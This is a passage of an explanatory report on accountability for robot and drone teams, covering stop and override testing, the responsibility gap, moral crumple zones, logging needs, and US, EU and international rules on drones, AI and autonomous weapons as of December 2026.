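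A stopping test should measure the time from when the danger becomes visible until the last robot reaches its safe state. If the Melbourne crew had timed only the order, the five seconds between the first attempt and the successful one would have looked excellent. The result should include the slowest robot and any that never responded, because the average can look good while one robot is still moving towards a person.

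Trainers can test overrides in a similar way, by changing a priority halfway through an exercise and recording how many robots change course, and how soon. They can also ask the designer, the operator and the commander separately who is responsible for the robots' choices and what the robots cannot do. If each says someone else is responsible, the team fails the tracing condition, however well the robots perform. Trainers should repeat all these tests with a full-sized team and part of the network switched off, because a supervisor who does well with ten connected robots may catch far fewer errors with 100.

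## Who is responsible for what the team does, and what do the rules require?

Many people shape what a robot team does, including those who designed the software, bought the robots, planned the mission and gave the orders. When the team harms someone, it may be unclear which of them should be held responsible. Assigning duties in advance settles many cases, provided the records show who did what. Most existing rules cover one machine or one system at a time and give little guidance on teams.

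### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 in a paper about machines that learn. People normally blame a machine's maker or user because that person could have foreseen what it would do. Matthias argued that this reason no longer applies when a machine keeps learning, because nobody can fully predict its behaviour. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He concluded that using them would be wrong, because it would be unfair to blame the programmer or commander for a war crime the weapon committed, and pointless to blame the machine.

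A robot team can also cause harm when every robot works as designed. For example, robots may block a doorway because each stops to avoid the others. An investigator may then find no broken part or bad order.

Even when nobody can be blamed for an accident, the law can make an employer compensate the victim without proof of fault. An organisation can also owe an explanation for an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

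### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but the automation had left them little chance to practise and then switched off when flying was especially difficult.

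The supervisor of a robot team is in a similar position. On paper, they can overrule any robot, but they may have only a few seconds for each decision. After the Melbourne drone show, for example, the pilot could easily have taken the blame for missing a wind reading that the crew did not know was on the screen.

Aviation regulators discussed the problem in July 2025 at a NASA meeting on flights in which a few people control many aircraft. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), someone asked a panel of regulators how to keep the human out of a moral crumple zone. The panel replied that automation shifts authority and responsibility between roles. It also expected the pilot to keep monitoring and take over when required, a role that puts operators in the crumple zone.

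### Assigning duties in advance

One way to address both problems is to agree before the mission on what each person must do. At the same meeting, Andy Lacher of NASA defined authority as the power to make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry out a task, and accountability as the obligation to answer for an action. People can delegate authority and responsibility to software, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable. A fire service can therefore let a learned policy allocate tasks, but someone must answer for the decision to use it.

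Suppose such a policy divides eight robots among the rooms of a burning warehouse. It sends the only robot with a thermal camera to the east wing, where the smoke is thinner and the robot can move faster. A worker in the west wing waits an extra 12 minutes for help.

| Who | Duty | What would show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Test the policy in smoke and tell buyers where it is unreliable | There were no smoke trials, or the fire service never received the results |
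| Employer | Choose a system that suits the work and provide enough trained staff | The service knew the policy was unreliable in smoke and used it anyway |
| Commander | Set the priorities and decide whether to use the system | The commander knew about the worker but did not give the west wing priority |
| Operator | Correct assignments that look wrong, in the time available | The screen showed the mistake in time and the operator ignored it |

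If someone failed in a duty, the table shows who is to blame, and it may be more than one person. But suppose the designer ran good smoke trials, the service trained its staff, the commander gave the west wing priority and the screen showed nothing unusual, yet a rare combination of heat and a blocked door led to a bad assignment. Nobody deserves blame, so that part of the responsibility gap remains. The fire service can still owe the worker compensation and an explanation, and the designer can have a duty to find and correct the fault.

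Assigned duties can also create a moral crumple zone. An employer could require the operator to check every assignment, then give them ten assignments a minute. A duty is fair only if the person has the information, time, training and authority to carry it out. According to NASA slides, the training for the usual US drone licence does not adequately prepare people to manage several drones, so an employer cannot treat the licence as proof that an operator is ready to do so.

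When two people share the work, their duties must be equally clear. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the NASA meeting that some drone operations became confused when a second operator was added without clearly defined roles. NASA's Langley centre plans to pass a faulty drone to a second operator, who can then concentrate on it. Both operators need to know exactly when control passes from one to the other.

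### A log that did not show who gave the order

Investigators need good records to check whether people met their duties. On 18 November 2021, OFFSET's two CCAST commanders directed a fleet together for the first time, one responsible for the west of their area and the other for the east. Nobody had designed the system for two commanders. According to Adams and colleagues, the log did not show which commander had issued each order.

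The other records from that afternoon had gaps too:

- The second commander launched the mission plan at 14:01, but its orders were missing from the log. The researchers knew about the launch from their notes, the video and the rise in the number of ground vehicles with tasks.
- The recorded number of vehicles with tasks only went up, so it did not show when vehicles had finished.
- The system did not accurately record which vehicles were active early in the shift, perhaps because two companies' fleets were sending data at once.
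- There were no position data while the network and vehicles restarted.
- The first commander's microphone recorded only two minutes of speech.

The commanders had difficulty telling their orders apart even at the time. They could talk to each other, but neither could see the other's orders until vehicles had received them. The second commander sometimes had to work out which of the two commanders had caused something near the boundary.

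In the last minutes, both commanders were sending vehicles to the east side. The second was trying to disable a target that needed several vehicles at once, while the first sent ten drones to inspect two buildings. If a drone had hit a crew member there, the second commander would have seemed responsible under the division by area, even if the first had given the order. An investigator would have had to rely on video, the commanders' memories and notes taken only because researchers were studying the shift.

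### What a usable record needs

A record that can settle such a question needs at least the following:

- **The person behind each order.** Every commander needs a personal login, and the log should include cancellations, stop orders and each release of a mission plan.
- **What that person could see.** This includes the age of the position data, since a commander may have acted sensibly on a picture that was half a minute old.
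- **What happened to the order.** The log should separate sending, receipt, acceptance and completion for each robot.
- **How the software chose.** For a learned policy, this means its version, inputs and scores, and which robots were available.
- **Which robots were real.** OFFSET mixed real and simulated vehicles, and confusing them could have endangered the crew.
- **A common clock and marked gaps.** Investigators need to put events in order and to tell a quiet robot from a missing record.
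- **Copies on the robots.** A central log loses data when the network fails, so each robot should store its own entries and send them later.

The basic entries are small enough to store. The short messages CTU-CRAS-NORLAB used underground were 35 bytes each. If 100 robots each stored one entry of that size per second, a two-hour mission would produce about 25 megabytes. Camera images and a policy's full inputs would take far more space.

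*GURU* has reviewers examine the recorded data, rule checks and confirmations that led to an action, rather than the language model's explanation of its own choice, which is not enough. Even a complete log may not show why a learned policy chose one robot over another, but engineers can use it to replay the situation with one input changed.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | Status | Groups or single machines |
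|---|---|---|
| US small-drone rules (Part 107) | In force | Single drones, with waivers for groups |
| US rules for flights beyond sight (Part 108) | Proposed, and not final on 3 December 2026 | Both, with groups approved case by case |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Start dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 in the 2024 text, with a later proposal to postpone them | AI systems, whether they control one robot or many |
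| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Mostly single machines, with some rules for linked ones |
| US policy on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) | Reissued in January 2023 | Weapon systems, with no limit on weapons per operator |
| International rules on autonomous weapons | Governments agreed in November 2026 to develop them | Undecided |

### Drones in American and European airspace

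*Part 107* (eCFR, 2016) of the US aviation regulations covers civil drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). As of June 2026, it prohibits anyone from piloting, or acting as visual observer for, more than one drone at a time. An operator who wants to fly several at once needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the drone company Tempest Droneworx.

The pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the drone's operation and has final authority over it. The pilot must also make sure the drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. If a waiver let one person fly 50 drones and left that duty unchanged, the pilot would be responsible for all 50 drones and for any tasks the software reassigned.

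A pilot must report an accident within ten days if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A swarm can therefore fail almost completely without the pilot having to report it under this rule. The loss of 427 drones in Melbourne's harbour, for example, would not by itself have met these conditions.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The agency would decide case by case whether an operator may fly several drones, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Higher-risk operations would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence. In a presentation, the FAA describes this as an "organizational responsibility model" centred on the operator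 and the manufacturer. It could reduce the pressure to blame one pilot, but a coordinator overseeing too many drones could still be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

The proposal requires much better reporting than Part 107 does, covering unplanned landings and losses of control or communication. Operators would also have to record which staff they assigned to each flight. These staffing records would not have resolved the OFFSET problem, because they would show that two commanders were on duty but not which of them gave an order.

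The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. In January 2026, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, it asked for more comments on how aircraft should make their positions known electronically and on who should give way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones, which could change who is at fault in a collision. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was due by 7 December.

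European regulators set the number of drones per pilot for each operation, based on a risk assessment and the expected workload, including during emergencies. Hately told the NASA meeting that one pilot typically flies four, and that some fly ten out of sight. In one approved light show, two pilots flew 600 drones with the help of four observers and a project manager. The drones in a light show usually follow planned routes, so that ratio would not suit a search in which robots keep changing their tasks.

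### European rules on AI and machinery

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it safely. Only some robot teams count as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that set priorities for emergency services or sort emergency patients, which might cover software that decides whom rescue robots help first. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes and leaves drone safety mainly to aviation law.

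Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This helps protect against the moral crumple zone, because the deployer cannot meet the duty just by naming an operator. The Act sets no maximum number of robots per person, so the deployer has to show that one person can really oversee a large team.

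High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, which deployers generally have to retain for at least six months. But the Act explicitly requires logs to identify the people involved only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance. A rescue team's log might therefore omit who gave each order without breaking that rule.

Under the 2024 text, these requirements apply to high-risk uses on the Act's list from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the current consolidated text before relying on the original dates.

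The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has rules for autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function that gives a person a complete and accurate view of its operation and warns of danger. The machine must not run when this function is inactive. This requirement suits a vehicle in a quarry with good radio coverage but is hard to reconcile with a robot that searches a mine beyond radio range.

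These supervision rules concern one machine at a time, but the regulation also covers assemblies, which are machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole. Stopping one machine in an assembly must also stop related equipment if its continued operation would be dangerous. A centrally controlled robot team might count as an assembly, but it is less clear whether a swarm without a central controller would. The regulation excludes machinery built specially for the military or police, and some machinery for nuclear sites, so it does not cover several of the most hazardous uses.

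### Weapons

The main US policy, the defence department's Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without further human action after activation. Senior officials must approve many such systems before development and again before use.

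The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It does not limit how many weapons one operator may supervise, so a swarm could count as one system. The reviewers would then have to decide whether one person's judgement is still "appropriate" for the whole swarm. *GURU* also mentions presidential guidance from June 2026, which requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

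On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

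Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision.

An earlier draft from the expert talks described an autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology. That wording could include a swarm, but it does not specify how many weapons one person may control or who is responsible when several commanders share them.
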